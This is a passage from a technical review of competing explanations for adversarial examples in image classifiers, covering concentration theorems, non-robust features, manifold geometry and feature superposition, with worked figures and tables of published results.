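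Shafahi and colleagues anticipated the objection for data on a low-dimensional manifold, where $U_c$ is infinite. They suggest adding a little random noise to every pixel to give the manifold some volume, then applying the theorem. But noise of up to 4/255 either way fills only about 1/32 of the range in each off-manifold direction. With n = 3,072 and k = 20, $U_c$ is still near $32^{3052}$, and the guarantee begins at a distance of about 58, while no two CIFAR-10 images are more than 55 apart.

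Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, avoid the problem by assuming that a generative model makes the images from normally distributed latent codes. Suppose that a step of length t in the codes moves the image by at most Lt, and that no class has more than half of the probability. Then the share of images with an error within η, counting only errors that the generator can itself produce, is at least

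$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\; e^{-(\eta/L)^2/2}$$

At η = 2L this is 83 percent. The guarantee no longer depends on n, so images may lie on an arbitrarily thin surface. The number of latent entries, k, matters instead. With 100 of them, L = 1, and images scaled to the same average length as the codes, a distance of 2 is a fifth of the length of an image. By comparison, the perturbations of length 0.3 that fool CIFAR-10 networks are about one percent of the length of a uniformly mid-grey image. If k is close to the estimates for real images, the theorem allows classifiers far more robust than current ones.

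They also show that off-manifold directions need not bring errors much closer. Any classifier can be changed so that it first replaces its input with the nearest image the generator can make. If an attacker moves a generated image by r, the replacement is at most r from the altered image, so it is at most 2r from the original. The new classifier's label can't change until 2r reaches the old classifier's distance to its nearest on-manifold error, so the new classifier's nearest error in any direction is at least half that far away.

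Human vision is a further difficulty for this view, because a theorem about every classifier also covers people, and people aren't fooled by the perturbations that fool networks. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi accept that if human vision is robust, no smooth generator with a high-dimensional latent space can describe natural images. Mahloujifar and colleagues can answer differently, because their theorem applies only to classifiers that already make some errors, and people make none by definition, since they supply the correct labels. But they leave open whether natural images are concentrated enough for the theorem to apply.

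Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, prove something close to a converse. A robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has most of its probability in a volume that shrinks exponentially with n. The box measurements suggest that real classes meet this condition. It isn't sufficient, because the classes must also be far enough apart, but if real classes meet it, the theorems don't show that adversarial examples of photographs are inevitable.

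### Networks with random weights

Networks have nearby adversarial examples before they have learned anything. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, consider a network with a fixed number of layers and independent, normally distributed weights. Provided that no layer is extremely narrow compared with the widest, they prove that for any input x, with probability at least 1 − p, a step along the gradient flips the sign of the output at a length of at most

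$$\|\delta\|_2 \le C\, \|x\|_2 \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/p)}{n}}$$

where C depends on the number of layers. The reason is the near-right angle between an image and random weights. A random linear function has a boundary at about $\|x\|_2/\sqrt{n}$, which is 1.8 percent of the image's length for CIFAR-10 and 0.26 percent for ImageNet. Most of the proof shows that the gradient of a random network barely changes over such a short distance, so the network behaves like a random linear function there.

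*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) extends the result to convolutional networks of any fixed depth and any width. But Bartlett and colleagues show that when the number of layers grows fast enough with n, a random network's output is nearly constant and there is no boundary to cross.

These theorems explain why Shamir and colleagues and Mickisch and colleagues found the decision boundary so close to images before training, but not why it is close afterwards. According to Mickisch and colleagues' measurements, the closeness after training comes from the training itself rather than from the random initial weights. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay nearly linear.

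### Are larger pictures easier to attack?

Shafahi and colleagues tested whether higher dimension alone brings errors closer by replacing each MNIST pixel with a b by b block of identical pixels. Any classifier for the original digits can handle the enlarged ones by averaging each block, and fooling it then takes an L2 perturbation b times as long, which is the same change per pixel. So the best possible robustness doesn't fall. Ordinary training still produced networks that were easier to fool at larger sizes. With adversarial training, doubling the side of the image doubled the L2 distance needed to fool the network, as expected.

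They also compared digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels (n = 3,136) with CIFAR-10 (n = 3,072). The CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. The difference must come from the images, since n is almost the same.

Repeating pixels adds no detail, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank large images instead. Their three collections were the vegetable seeds in 15 classes, 30 kinds of food, and AI-generated pictures that the network had to assign to one of ten image generators. Each came in four sizes, from 64 to 400 pixels a side, so n ranged from 12,288 to 480,000. For each collection and size, they trained four types of network in four ways (ordinary training, adversarial training, and two kinds of clean-up applied to the input), for 192 networks in all. They then found the mean squared change per pixel value that was enough to fool each network on 90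 percent of the images it had classified correctly.

The table gives the most robust network at each size, with the mean squared changes converted to brightness steps out of 255 and to L2 lengths.

| Collection | Typical change per pixel value, 64 → 400 pixels a side | L2 length, 64 → 400 pixels a side |
|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 6.6 → 1.7 steps | 2.9 → 4.6 |
| Food | 4.5 → 1.9 steps | 2.0 → 5.2 |
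| AI-generated pictures | 2.2 → 0.4 steps | 0.9 → 1.2 |

Larger pictures needed a much smaller change per pixel, but a longer perturbation overall. If n had no effect on robustness, as in Tanay and Griffin's enlarged digits, the change per pixel would have stayed the same and the L2 length would have grown 6.25 times. If the boundary had stayed at a fixed L2 distance, the change per pixel would have fallen by a factor of 6.25. The results lie between these two cases, and those for the seeds and the AI-generated pictures are closer to the fixed-distance case.

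This is the best evidence that trained networks become more fragile as n grows, but it doesn't isolate geometry as the cause. Large photographs contain fine texture that small ones lack, and relying on it may make a network easier to fool. The effect was largest for the AI-generated pictures, where the clues to the right answer are probably faintest. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is geometry, the data or the networks.

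They also asked how much more it costs to choose the wrong label. If every class fills at least a share $V_0$ of the space, their extension of Shafahi and colleagues' theorem gives an extra L2 distance of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/V_0)}{\pi}}$$

which is only 1.5 for a thousand equal classes, whatever n is. The theorem has the same unrealistic assumption about how images are spread, but the experiments agree with its main point. Averaged over target labels, perturbations with a chosen label were about 1.9 times as long as the others for the smallest pictures. For the largest, the factor was 1.5 for seeds, 1.6 for food and 2.0 for AI-generated pictures. A cat that is close to some wrong label is therefore usually not much farther from "guacamole".

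### The pattern of the perturbation

A large input dimension n explains why a perturbation can be faint, but not why it looks like noise. An equally faint perturbation could look like a picture of guacamole. The concentration theorems give only the distance to an error, not its direction. Near a flat boundary, the shortest perturbation follows the gradient, so its appearance depends on what the network has learned.

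Experiments with linear classifiers confirm this. Goodfellow and colleagues saw nothing recognisable in the signs of the weights that separate 3s from 7s. Tanay and Griffin looked at the weights themselves and found a smooth pattern, much like the average 3 minus the average 7. They contrast it with the fine-grained perturbation that makes GoogLeNet classify a panda as a gibbon. If near-linearity were the whole explanation, the weight pattern and the perturbation should look more alike.

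A perturbation also doesn't have to look like noise to work. In one demonstration, Fawzi and colleagues built a perturbation using only the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", scaled and shifted to different places in the picture. The writing was too faint to see, but it made the network label the picture a pineapple.

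## The view that the apparent noise carries information about the class

Weights that look meaningless to a person can still classify well, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' classifier for 3s and 7s. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) uses patterns of this kind to explain adversarial examples in general. Training rewards only accuracy, so a classifier learns to use anything in the images that predicts the label, including patterns too faint for a person to notice. A small perturbation can reverse these faint patterns. On this view, the perturbation looks like static to us but changes the network's answer through the same patterns that make the network accurate on real photographs.

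### What makes a feature non-robust

Take two classes with labels y = 1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. Ilyas and colleagues call it ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] \ge \rho$$

and γ-robustly useful if it still predicts the label after the worst permitted perturbation:

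$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma$$

Here Δ(x) is the set of permitted perturbations of x. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition for some ρ clearly above zero, but not the second for any γ ≥ 0.

For example, suppose that every CIFAR-10 image of one class contains a fixed pattern of L2 length 0.2, and every image of the other class contains its negative. If the pattern is spread evenly over the image's 3,072 values, it changes each by about 0.0036, which is less than one brightness step. If other variation along the pattern has a standard deviation of 0.1, the sign of this feature gives the right label 97.7 percent of the time, and the feature's usefulness is 0.89. A perturbation of length 0.5 in the direction opposite to each image's pattern lowers the usefulness to −1.34, and the sign is then right about 0.1 percent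 of the time. The random offsets in Haldar and colleagues' model are features of this kind.

Ilyas and colleagues also analyse a case that shows why the perturbation need not resemble the other class. The two classes are normally distributed around averages μ and −μ, with the same covariance matrix Σ. The most accurate classifier gives x the label

$$\mathrm{sign}\left(x^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu\right)$$

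so it gives most weight to directions in which the images vary little compared with the gap between the classes. Adversarial training replaces Σ with

$$\Sigma_r = \frac{1}{2}\Sigma + \frac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\frac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma + \frac{1}{4}\Sigma^2}$$

where I is the identity matrix and λ gets smaller as the permitted perturbation grows. Suppose there are two coordinates. In one, the class averages are ±1 and the standard deviation is 1. In the other, the averages are ±0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.05.

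| Boundary | Accuracy | Distance from a class average | Angle between the shortest perturbation and the line joining the averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular to the line joining the averages | 84% | 1.00 | 0° |
| Most accurate | 99% | 0.12 | 83° |
| Adversarially trained, λ = 10 | 86% | 0.77 | 40° |

The most accurate boundary is tilted, as Tanay and Griffin's boundaries were, but the tilt arises because the second coordinate is the better predictor, not because of overfitting. In photographs, broad smooth patterns account for most of the variance, so a classifier that favours low-variance directions would respond to fine-grained patterns, and its perturbations would look like static.

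### Training on images that all look mislabelled

All this assumes that real photographs contain such features. Ilyas and colleagues tested for them in four steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original images.
2. For each training image, pick a target class and find a small perturbation that makes this network assign the image to it.
3. Label the altered image with the target class.
4. Train a new network from fresh random weights on the altered images only, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

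The CIFAR-10 perturbations had an L2 length of at most 0.5, or about 2.3 brightness steps per value if spread evenly. To a person, the new training set looks mislabeled, with a dog labeled "frog" and a cat labeled "deer". In the random-target version, any class could be the target, so the visible content of an image is almost useless for predicting its label. In the fixed-shift version, the target was always the next class on the list, so every dog was labeled "frog".

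| Training images | Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on unaltered Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Originals with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, fixed shift | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet sorts some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad groups, such as dogs, birds and insects. Guessing would score 10 percent on CIFAR-10.

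The fixed-shift result is more surprising, although the score is lower. Those training images contain a perfectly reliable visible rule, that anything resembling a dog is labeled "frog", and a network that learned it would get nearly every unaltered image wrong. The new network followed the visible rule on only 16.2 percent of test images and gave the correct label on 43.7 percent. When Ilyas and colleagues computed the perturbations on an adversarially trained network, the new network followed the visible rule on 65.5 percent of images and gave the correct label on only 5.8 percent. So the useful information came from the ordinary network's perturbations and not from the procedure itself.

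In the random-target version, a perturbation towards "frog" might add a trace of visible frog, and a network could learn from that trace because nothing else in the image predicts the label. Perturbations from the adversarially trained network gave 25.2 percent accuracy in this version, so the effect is real. Ilyas and colleagues cite a measurement by Gabriel Goh, who found that it accounts for a small amount of accuracy. In the fixed-shift version, such a trace would have to outweigh the whole visible dog.

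A companion experiment used CIFAR-10 training images rebuilt to keep only what an adversarially trained network responds to. Each rebuilt image started as an unrelated image and was altered until that network's last hidden layer gave nearly the same output as for the original. Ordinary training on the rebuilt images produced a network with 85.4 percent accuracy on unaltered images and 48.2 percent against perturbations of length 0.25. Ordinary training on the originals gives 95.3 and 4.5 percent. When an ordinary network guided the rebuilding, robust accuracy was only 0.8 percent. The training method was the same each time, so much of the fragility must come from what the images contain. But adversarial training reaches 82.5 percent against perturbations of that length, so changing the images closes only about half the gap.

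These experiments are evidence against overfitting as the main cause. If the perturbations reflected chance patterns in the original network's training sample, a new network could not use them to classify test images that neither network was trained on.

It is less clear why people miss these patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that our eyes may not be sharp enough, or that we can't take in fine patterns spread across a whole image. It also describes an experiment in which people guessed the labels a computer would give to adversarial images, and did well above chance on most of them. People may therefore be able to see more of these patterns than it seems, at least when they know they are looking for a machine's answer.

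### A shifted manifold instead of features

Shamir and colleagues explain the fixed-shift result without assuming that the perturbation contains anything predictive. In their simplified version with two classes, cats and guacamole, the image manifold lies at height 0, and points above the decision boundary count as cats. The original network's boundary runs below the cats at height −ε and above the guacamole at height ε. The attack lowers the cats to −2ε and raises the guacamole to 2ε, so the two swap labels.

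The new network needs a boundary just above the lowered cats, which are now labeled guacamole, and just below the raised guacamole, which is labeled cat. If its dimples are also ε deep, its boundary runs at −ε near the cats and ε near the guacamole, where the original one was. An unaltered cat at height 0 is above the boundary, so the new network labels it correctly.

The argument depends on the dimples being shallow, as the dimpled manifold model predicts. A boundary that followed the visible rule, which classifies everything near the cats as guacamole, whatever its height, would fit the altered images just as well but misclassify the unaltered ones.

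I don't think this picture extends to the random-target version, where images of cats and guacamole each get both labels equally often. If the perturbations all have the same length, every part of the manifold has images labelled "cat" at height 2ε and images labelled "guacamole" at −2ε. The natural boundary is midway between them, at height 0, where the unaltered images lie, so the new network would classify those images no better than chance. The same symmetry holds with ten classes, yet the network reached 63.3 percent accuracy. The simplest explanation is that unaltered images of different classes already differ slightly along the directions of the perturbations, as Ilyas and colleagues argue.

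Shamir and colleagues call the two accounts complementary and say that off-manifold directions correspond to non-robust features. Both accounts can be true if each class has its own surface, slightly displaced from the others. The displacement is then perpendicular to the surface at every image but still predicts the class. The accounts still disagree about adversarial training. Ilyas and colleagues argue that it makes the network stop relying on fragile patterns, while in the dimpled model the network keeps a similar boundary with deeper dimples.

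### Perturbations that teach a new network nothing

Some perturbations carry no such information. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) looked for perturbations that fooled one CIFAR-10 network but not ten others that differed from it only in their random starting weights. He then repeated the fixed-shift experiment with these perturbations. The table compares them with ordinary PGD perturbations of the same maximum size.

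| Perturbations | Fool their own network | Give a fresh network the same wrong label | Accuracy of a network trained on them | That network follows the visible rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L-infinity 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L-infinity 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, L2 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

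So a network can have both kinds of weakness at the same image. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed every adversarial example comes from useful features, only that useful non-robust features exist and that fixing a network's plain errors won't remove them. Nakkiran also had to add a condition to get uninformative perturbations, while an ordinary search finds informative ones. But his figures for ordinary L-infinity perturbations are less impressive than the original ones, and with them the network followed the visible rule more often than the perturbations.

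Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile patterns. Its images are all black or all white, with a little noise on each pixel and the wrong label on one in ten. On a scale where black is −1 and white is 1, a simple linear classifier withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet18 (an 18-layer image network) trained on 10,000 such images was still robust after one epoch, but once it fitted 99.9 percent of the labels, it failed on almost all test images after a change of 0.01 per pixel. Fitting the wrong labels made the network vulnerable, much as fitting pure-noise images did to Tanay and Griffin's linear classifier.

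His other objection is to the definition. For any robust feature f, there is another function that equals f on all real images but changes sharply right next to them. This function meets the formal definition of a useful, non-robust feature, so every dataset has such features and we learn nothing about the data from the definition. Anders and colleagues used the same freedom to choose a function's values away from the data in their loan example. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition is looser than what they mean. They answer that a network trained on perturbations of such an artificial feature would not classify unaltered images correctly, and theirs did. I find this convincing, but it means their argument depends on the experiment rather than the definition.

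### The directions a network classifies by

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, had reached a similar view by a different route. For each class, they found the directions in pixel space along which the decision boundary curves most, averaged over many images. Moving along one of these directions had much the same effect whatever the image was. A faint diamond pattern, for instance, pushed CIFAR-10 images of all kinds towards "frog". The score for a class was roughly a sum

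$$F(x) \approx G(x \cdot d) + H(x_{\perp})$$

where d is the direction, $x_\perp$ is the rest of the image, and G and H are two separate functions.

If a network classifies by such directions, it should remain fairly accurate when the images contain little else. Jetley and colleagues tested this by keeping only the images' components along a limited number of directions. Keeping the most curved directions preserved much of the accuracy, while keeping the same number of the flattest ones preserved far less. Adversarial perturbations also had most of their length in the most curved directions. Attacks confined to directions useful for classifying needed only short perturbations, while attacks confined to other directions needed long ones.

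This makes the vulnerability hard to remove by discarding directions. Shrinking ImageNet pictures from 227 to 100 pixels a side and enlarging them again reduced the success rate of existing perturbations from 100 to 42 percent, but it also lowered accuracy from 57.8 to 48.1 percent. Perturbations ten times as long succeeded 88 percent of the time, though they were still only about 1.5 percent of the length of an image.

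Jetley and colleagues found that the sets of directions that allowed the shortest adversarial perturbations were also the ones in which a person could still recognise the object. They argue that these directions carry good information and that the fault lies more with the network, which uses the information crudely by adding up how strongly an image matches a few patterns.

Jetley and colleagues found that perturbations of MNIST and CIFAR images were shortest along directions in which the images had large components. This conflicts less than it seems to with the idea that perturbations follow directions in which images hardly vary. They used one set of directions for the whole dataset, but the directions perpendicular to a curved manifold, such as a circle, change from point to point. A perturbation can therefore follow a pattern that varies a lot across the dataset and still be perpendicular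 to the manifold at the image where it starts.

### Transfer between networks as a test

The competing accounts predict different amounts of transfer between networks. Perturbations that exploited only leftover starting weights would have to be about 54 times as long to fool a second CIFAR-10 network as to fool the first. Nakkiran's ordinary L2 perturbations were only about eight times the average length of 0.3 that Shamir and colleagues needed to fool one network, yet they made a freshly trained network give the chosen wrong label 82.5 percent of the time. That much transfer is consistent with shared features and rules out leftover starting weights as the explanation.

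High transfer doesn't prove that the shared patterns are useful, because networks trained on the same images by the same method might share a mistake. Ilyas and colleagues looked for a link between transfer and usefulness by training five network designs on the fixed-shift images made with a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from those images, judged by accuracy on unaltered ones, were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's perturbations. Nakkiran's perturbations fit the same trend, since they don't transfer and training on them doesn't help a network classify unaltered images. Five designs is a small sample, though, and a design that closely resembles a ResNet-50 might score high on both measures for that reason alone.

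A shared manifold would also lead to transfer, but only if different networks were sensitive to the same off-manifold directions, out of the thousands that exist. Recent results suggest that they mostly aren't. Liu, Guo and Gao (2026), in *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds*, tested perturbations made for a ResNet-50 on 12 other ImageNet networks. Ordinary PGD perturbations fooled them 15.2 percent of the time on average. Suppressing the off-manifold components raised this to 20.2 percent, which suggests that those components are largely specific to one network.

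The evidence is indirect, because Liu and colleagues approximated the manifold by resizing the images. Resizing removes fine detail whether or not it lies off the manifold. But some generative models, which should follow the manifold more closely, improved their full method by another four or five percentage points.

The result is hard to reconcile with simply equating off-manifold directions with non-robust features, since non-robust features should transfer between networks. Nakkiran instead placed features along the manifold and random errors off it, though he didn't measure either. A middle position is possible because there are thousands of off-manifold directions. A few could separate the classes and be common to all networks, while the rest could depend on each network's design and starting weights.

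The ordinary perturbations fooled DenseNet, a convolutional network like the ResNet-50, 37.5 percent of the time, but fooled ConViT, a transformer-based network, only 5.6 percent of the time. Both learn from the same kind of photographs, so the fragile patterns a network uses must depend on its design as well as its data.

### Features that share directions

A newer account places the fragility in how a network stores features. A layer with d units can represent only d features along perpendicular directions. If most features are absent from most images, the layer can represent many more by letting their directions overlap a little. Researchers call this superposition. If feature j has direction $v_j$, of length 1, and strength $a_j$, the layer's state is $h = \sum_j a_j v_j$, and reading off feature j gives

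$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i \,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

The sum on the right is interference. It stays small on ordinary images because few features are present at once, but an attacker can raise many features slightly. If feature j overlaps by 0.1 with each of 300 others, raising each of those by 0.02 changes the reading of feature j by 0.6. The tiny changes add up across features in the same way that they add up across pixels in Goodfellow and colleagues' argument.

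In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) use superposition to explain why the perturbation looks like noise. The attack works through features that have nothing in common except that they overlap with the target, so their mixture doesn't resemble anything in particular.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the idea on an artificial task. Each input lists the evidence for several classes, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence, so it is easy to calculate whether a perturbation has changed the correct class. The network passed the input through a narrow hidden layer. With as many hidden units as classes, it stored the classes along perpendicular directions, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. With fewer units, adversarial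 examples appeared, and for a fixed number of units, robust accuracy fell as the number of classes grew.

They then trained networks with seven classes and two hidden units from different starting weights. When the evidence for each class occurred independently, the networks arranged their seven directions differently and only 5 percent of attacks transferred. When the evidence occurred in pairs, 33 percent of attacks transferred. When the classes formed a ring and neighbours tended to occur together, nearly every network learned the same arrangement and 98 percent of attacks transferred. The best perturbation depends only on the angles between the directions, so it stays the same if a network rotates the whole arrangement. In this account, networks share perturbations because correlations in the data lead them to pack their features in the same way.

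The evidence from real images is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer before the output of vision transformers and used the output weights to predict how an attack would shift the scores of classes other than the original and the target. For CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and measured shifts was 0.89 with two units in the narrow layer, but only 0.16 with ten. The high correlation with two units isn't surprising, because the attack has few ways to move the layer's state. Without a narrow layer, the correlation was 0.14 under the lightest weight decay they tried and 0.79 under the heaviest. So in a network trained with light weight decay, overlap between the output classes explains little of an attack's pattern, though features in earlier layers may also overlap.

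Gorton and Lewis also tested the reverse, whether making a network more robust reduces superposition. In a small network that stores 100 features in 20 units, adversarial training reduced the number of features per unit, and features overlapped about twice as much in ordinary networks as in robust ones. Because nobody can directly count the features in a real network, they trained sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a layer's state from a few active features at a time, on ResNet18 networks. The reconstruction error was smaller for more robust networks, which they take as a sign of less superposition. But Ilyas and colleagues would predict the same result, because a network that stops using fragile patterns has fewer features to store.

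Ilyas and colleagues attribute the fragility to the pattern itself, which is faint in the photographs, while Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on what its direction overlaps with. Stevinson and colleagues expect the resulting perturbations to lie off the manifold, because real images never contain features in those combinations. Their account makes the mislabelled training set harder to explain, since an odd mixture of unrelated features should teach a new network little about real frogs. Gorton and Lewis answer that the mixture consists of features that are useful in themselves, but they have not tested whether a new network learns from it for that reason. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is enough to produce adversarial examples, not that it is the usual cause.

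## The view that each class fills too many dimensions of input space

Stevinson and colleagues look for the fault in how a network stores features. Salvatore and colleagues look at the inputs instead, and ask how much of pixel space a network accepts as a cat. If $p_c(x)$ is the probability that the network gives class c for input x, they define the perceptual manifold of c as the set of all inputs that get at least some high probability τ:

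$$M_c = \{x \in [0,1]^n : p_c(x) \ge \tau\}$$

The set contains every input the network classifies as a cat with high confidence, including images no camera could produce. Although it is called a manifold, its definition does not require it to be a thin surface like the data manifold.

The hypothesis is that the set of inputs a network assigns to a class extends through nearly all n dimensions of pixel space, while photographs of that class vary in about 20. A set that spreads so widely passes close to every point in the space, including every photograph of a dog. If so, the dimension of this set matters much more than the dimension of the data.

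### Climbing from noise into a class

To sample a region, Salvatore and colleagues start from a noise image, with each pixel value drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. They follow the gradient of $\log p_c$ uphill, clipping pixel values to the range 0 to 1, and stop when $p_c$ reaches 0.9 (0.8 for ImageNet). They repeat this from a million starting images to get a million points in the region. They then estimate the region's dimension with the participation ratio and the two-nearest-neighbour method, which they also use on photographs.

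For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the participation ratio is about 3,060 out of 3,072. For an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, it is over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs of one class. CLIP is a network that scores how well a picture matches a text. Its region for a string of random letters was about as large as its regions for real captions such as "a photo of a bedroom", and the samples looked like noise in every case.

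They then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks, mostly from the RobustBench leaderboard. The participation ratio fell as robust accuracy rose, although nobody had trained the networks to reduce it. For the most robust networks it was still around 250 on average, against about 10 for photographs. The ratio also varies a lot between classes of the same network, and only the classes with the lowest ratios gave samples that a person could recognise:

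| Robust accuracy of the network | Participation ratios | Recognisable samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | about 3,060 on average | None |
| 43.21% | 1,397 (dog) to 3,016 (frog) | None |
| 60.04% | 289 (horse), 307 (dog) | Horse, dog |
| 71.07% | 80 (deer), 133 (dog), 140 (horse) | Deer, dog, horse |

The second row fits the hypothesis poorly. That network resists attacks on 43 percent of test images, yet its frog region has almost the same participation ratio as an ordinary network's. Its dog region has less than half that ratio, so the drop in dimension that accompanies robustness can be large for one class and tiny for another.

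### How far a random point is from a region

Salvatore and colleagues connect dimension with distance using a simple model in which the class region is a solid d-dimensional ellipsoid centred on a random point in the n-dimensional cube of possible images. They ask how far another random point is from the ellipsoid.

Each coordinate of a random point has variance 1/12, so each coordinate of the difference between the two points has variance 1/6. The n − d coordinates perpendicular to the ellipsoid contribute (n − d)/6 to the squared distance. Within the ellipsoid's own d dimensions, the random point is about $\sqrt{d/6}$ from the centre, and only the part beyond the ellipsoid's surface counts. To work out that part, Salvatore and colleagues replace the ellipsoid with a ball whose radius r is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's semi-axes. The average squared distance is then about

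$$\frac{n-d}{6} + h^2, \qquad \text{where } h = \sqrt{d/6} - r \text{ if this is positive, and } h = 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

With n = 3,072 and d = 20, the first term is 509, so the distance is at least 22.6. With d = 3,060, the first term is 2, but the second can range from 0 to 510, depending on the size of the ellipsoid. A ball of radius 1 with all 3,072 dimensions is still at a squared distance of about 468. A high-dimensional region is therefore close only if it is also wide in most of its dimensions.

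A full-dimensional ball with the same spread as uniform noise has a radius of 16, and the formula then gives a squared distance of 44. That distance is above zero only because the ball's centre is placed at random. A region that filled the cube would be centred in the middle of it, and the same calculation would give zero.

For real networks, Salvatore and colleagues measured the squared distance from each noise image to the point where gradient ascent ended. It was close to zero for the regions with the highest participation ratios and rose to about 600 for those with the lowest, though the formula gives at most n/6, or 512. Gradient ascent probably overshoots because it doesn't look for the nearest point in the region and tends to push pixel values towards black or white, so the measured distances are upper limits on the true ones.

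### What the samples inherit from the noise

Strictly speaking, each of these regions has dimension n, whether the network is robust or fragile. A network's output changes continuously with its input, so if $p_c$ is above 0.9 at some point, it is also above 0.9 throughout a small n-dimensional ball around that point. Robustness even requires such a ball around each photograph. The participation ratio, which measures how evenly the samples spread over the n directions, does vary from network to network.

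That spread depends on where the samples started. Suppose each noise image moves a distance of 1 along the same line, forward or backward at random. The participation ratio of the end points is still about 2,940, because the noise images are typically a distance of 16 from the centre of the cube and such small moves barely change their spread. Short climbs therefore guarantee a high ratio, whatever the shape of the region, so the regions' high measured dimension and their closeness to noise images may not be separate findings.

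The figures for ordinary networks fit this suspicion closely. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show that the participation ratio comes out too low when the number of samples N is limited. When every pixel is observed, the bias is roughly

$$\frac{1}{k_{\text{measured}}} \approx \frac{1}{N} + \frac{1}{k_{\text{true}}}$$

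With a million samples, pure noise should score about 3,063 in 3,072 dimensions and about 130,800 in 150,528 dimensions. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network and the ResNet-50 have almost exactly these scores. The 12 dimensions apparently missing on CIFAR-10 are therefore mostly due to the sample size, and the samples are about as spread out as pure noise.

Other measurements by Salvatore and colleagues are consistent with this. The ordinary network's samples have a variance very close to 0.1 in every direction, compared with 0.083 for uniform noise. Coarse and fine patterns are also equally strong in the samples, as they are in white noise, whereas coarse patterns dominate photographs.

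If the starting points determine the result, different starting points should give different dimensions for the same region. An online critique of the paper reports such a difference. Climbs that began from pictures of a single uniform colour gave a participation ratio of about 3 and a two-nearest-neighbour estimate of about 13. These pictures differ only in their amounts of red, green and blue, so their participation ratio is at most 3 before the climb begins.

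Salvatore and colleagues also climbed to each network's "truck" region from photographs of other classes, and compared the distances with those from noise. The two distances were strongly correlated across networks, and those from photographs were slightly shorter. This answers the worry that the regions might be close to noise but far from real images. It doesn't answer the circularity objection, because the check measured distances and not dimensions. If photographs needed only short climbs, the end points would have kept the participation ratio of photographs, and the same truck region would have seemed to have a few dozen dimensions at most.

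### Dimension, volume and confidence

The participation ratio doesn't measure volume. Salvatore and colleagues call networks "exponentially misaligned" with people because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, so a region with thousands of extra dimensions should hold exponentially more images. But a network can't give an image a probability of 0.9 for two classes, so the ten CIFAR-10 regions don't overlap, and on average each fills at most a tenth of the cube. For ImageNet the average is at most a thousandth. A region made of thin threads or scattered specks could come close to every image while filling far less of the cube.

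Distance is better evidence about volume. The concentration inequality behind Shafahi and colleagues' theorem applies exactly to uniform noise, which, unlike photographs, fills the cube evenly. It implies that any region with a tenth of the cube's volume is within a distance of 1.5 of 99 percent of noise images, and that a region more than 5 away from half of all noise images has less than $10^{-34}$ of the volume. If the regions of the most robust networks are anywhere near as far away as the climbs suggest, they must be extraordinarily small. This supports part of the hypothesis without estimating dimension, but it doesn't show how much volume an ordinary network's regions have.

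The fixed confidence threshold also weakens the comparison between robust and ordinary networks. On ImageNet photographs that they label correctly, robust networks typically give the right class a probability of only 60 to 70 percent, while ordinary ones often give 85 percent or more. With a threshold of 0.8, a typical photograph of a cat therefore lies outside a robust network's cat region. To reach that region, a climb must attain a higher confidence than the network has in most real cats, which would make the climb longer even if the decision boundaries were in the same places. Setting each network's threshold at its usual confidence on real photographs would be fairer. Salvatore and colleagues also had to add noise or momentum to some climbs, mostly for the more robust networks, so the sampling was not identical either.

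An attacker doesn't need the network to be this confident or to choose a particular class. A network with 71 percent robust accuracy mislabels 29 percent of test images when each pixel value can change by up to 8/255. The whole change then has an L2 length of at most 1.7, so its squared length is at most about 3, compared with hundreds for a climb into one of the low-dimensional regions. Both the climbs and the attacks get longer as networks become more robust.

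### Slices through photographs

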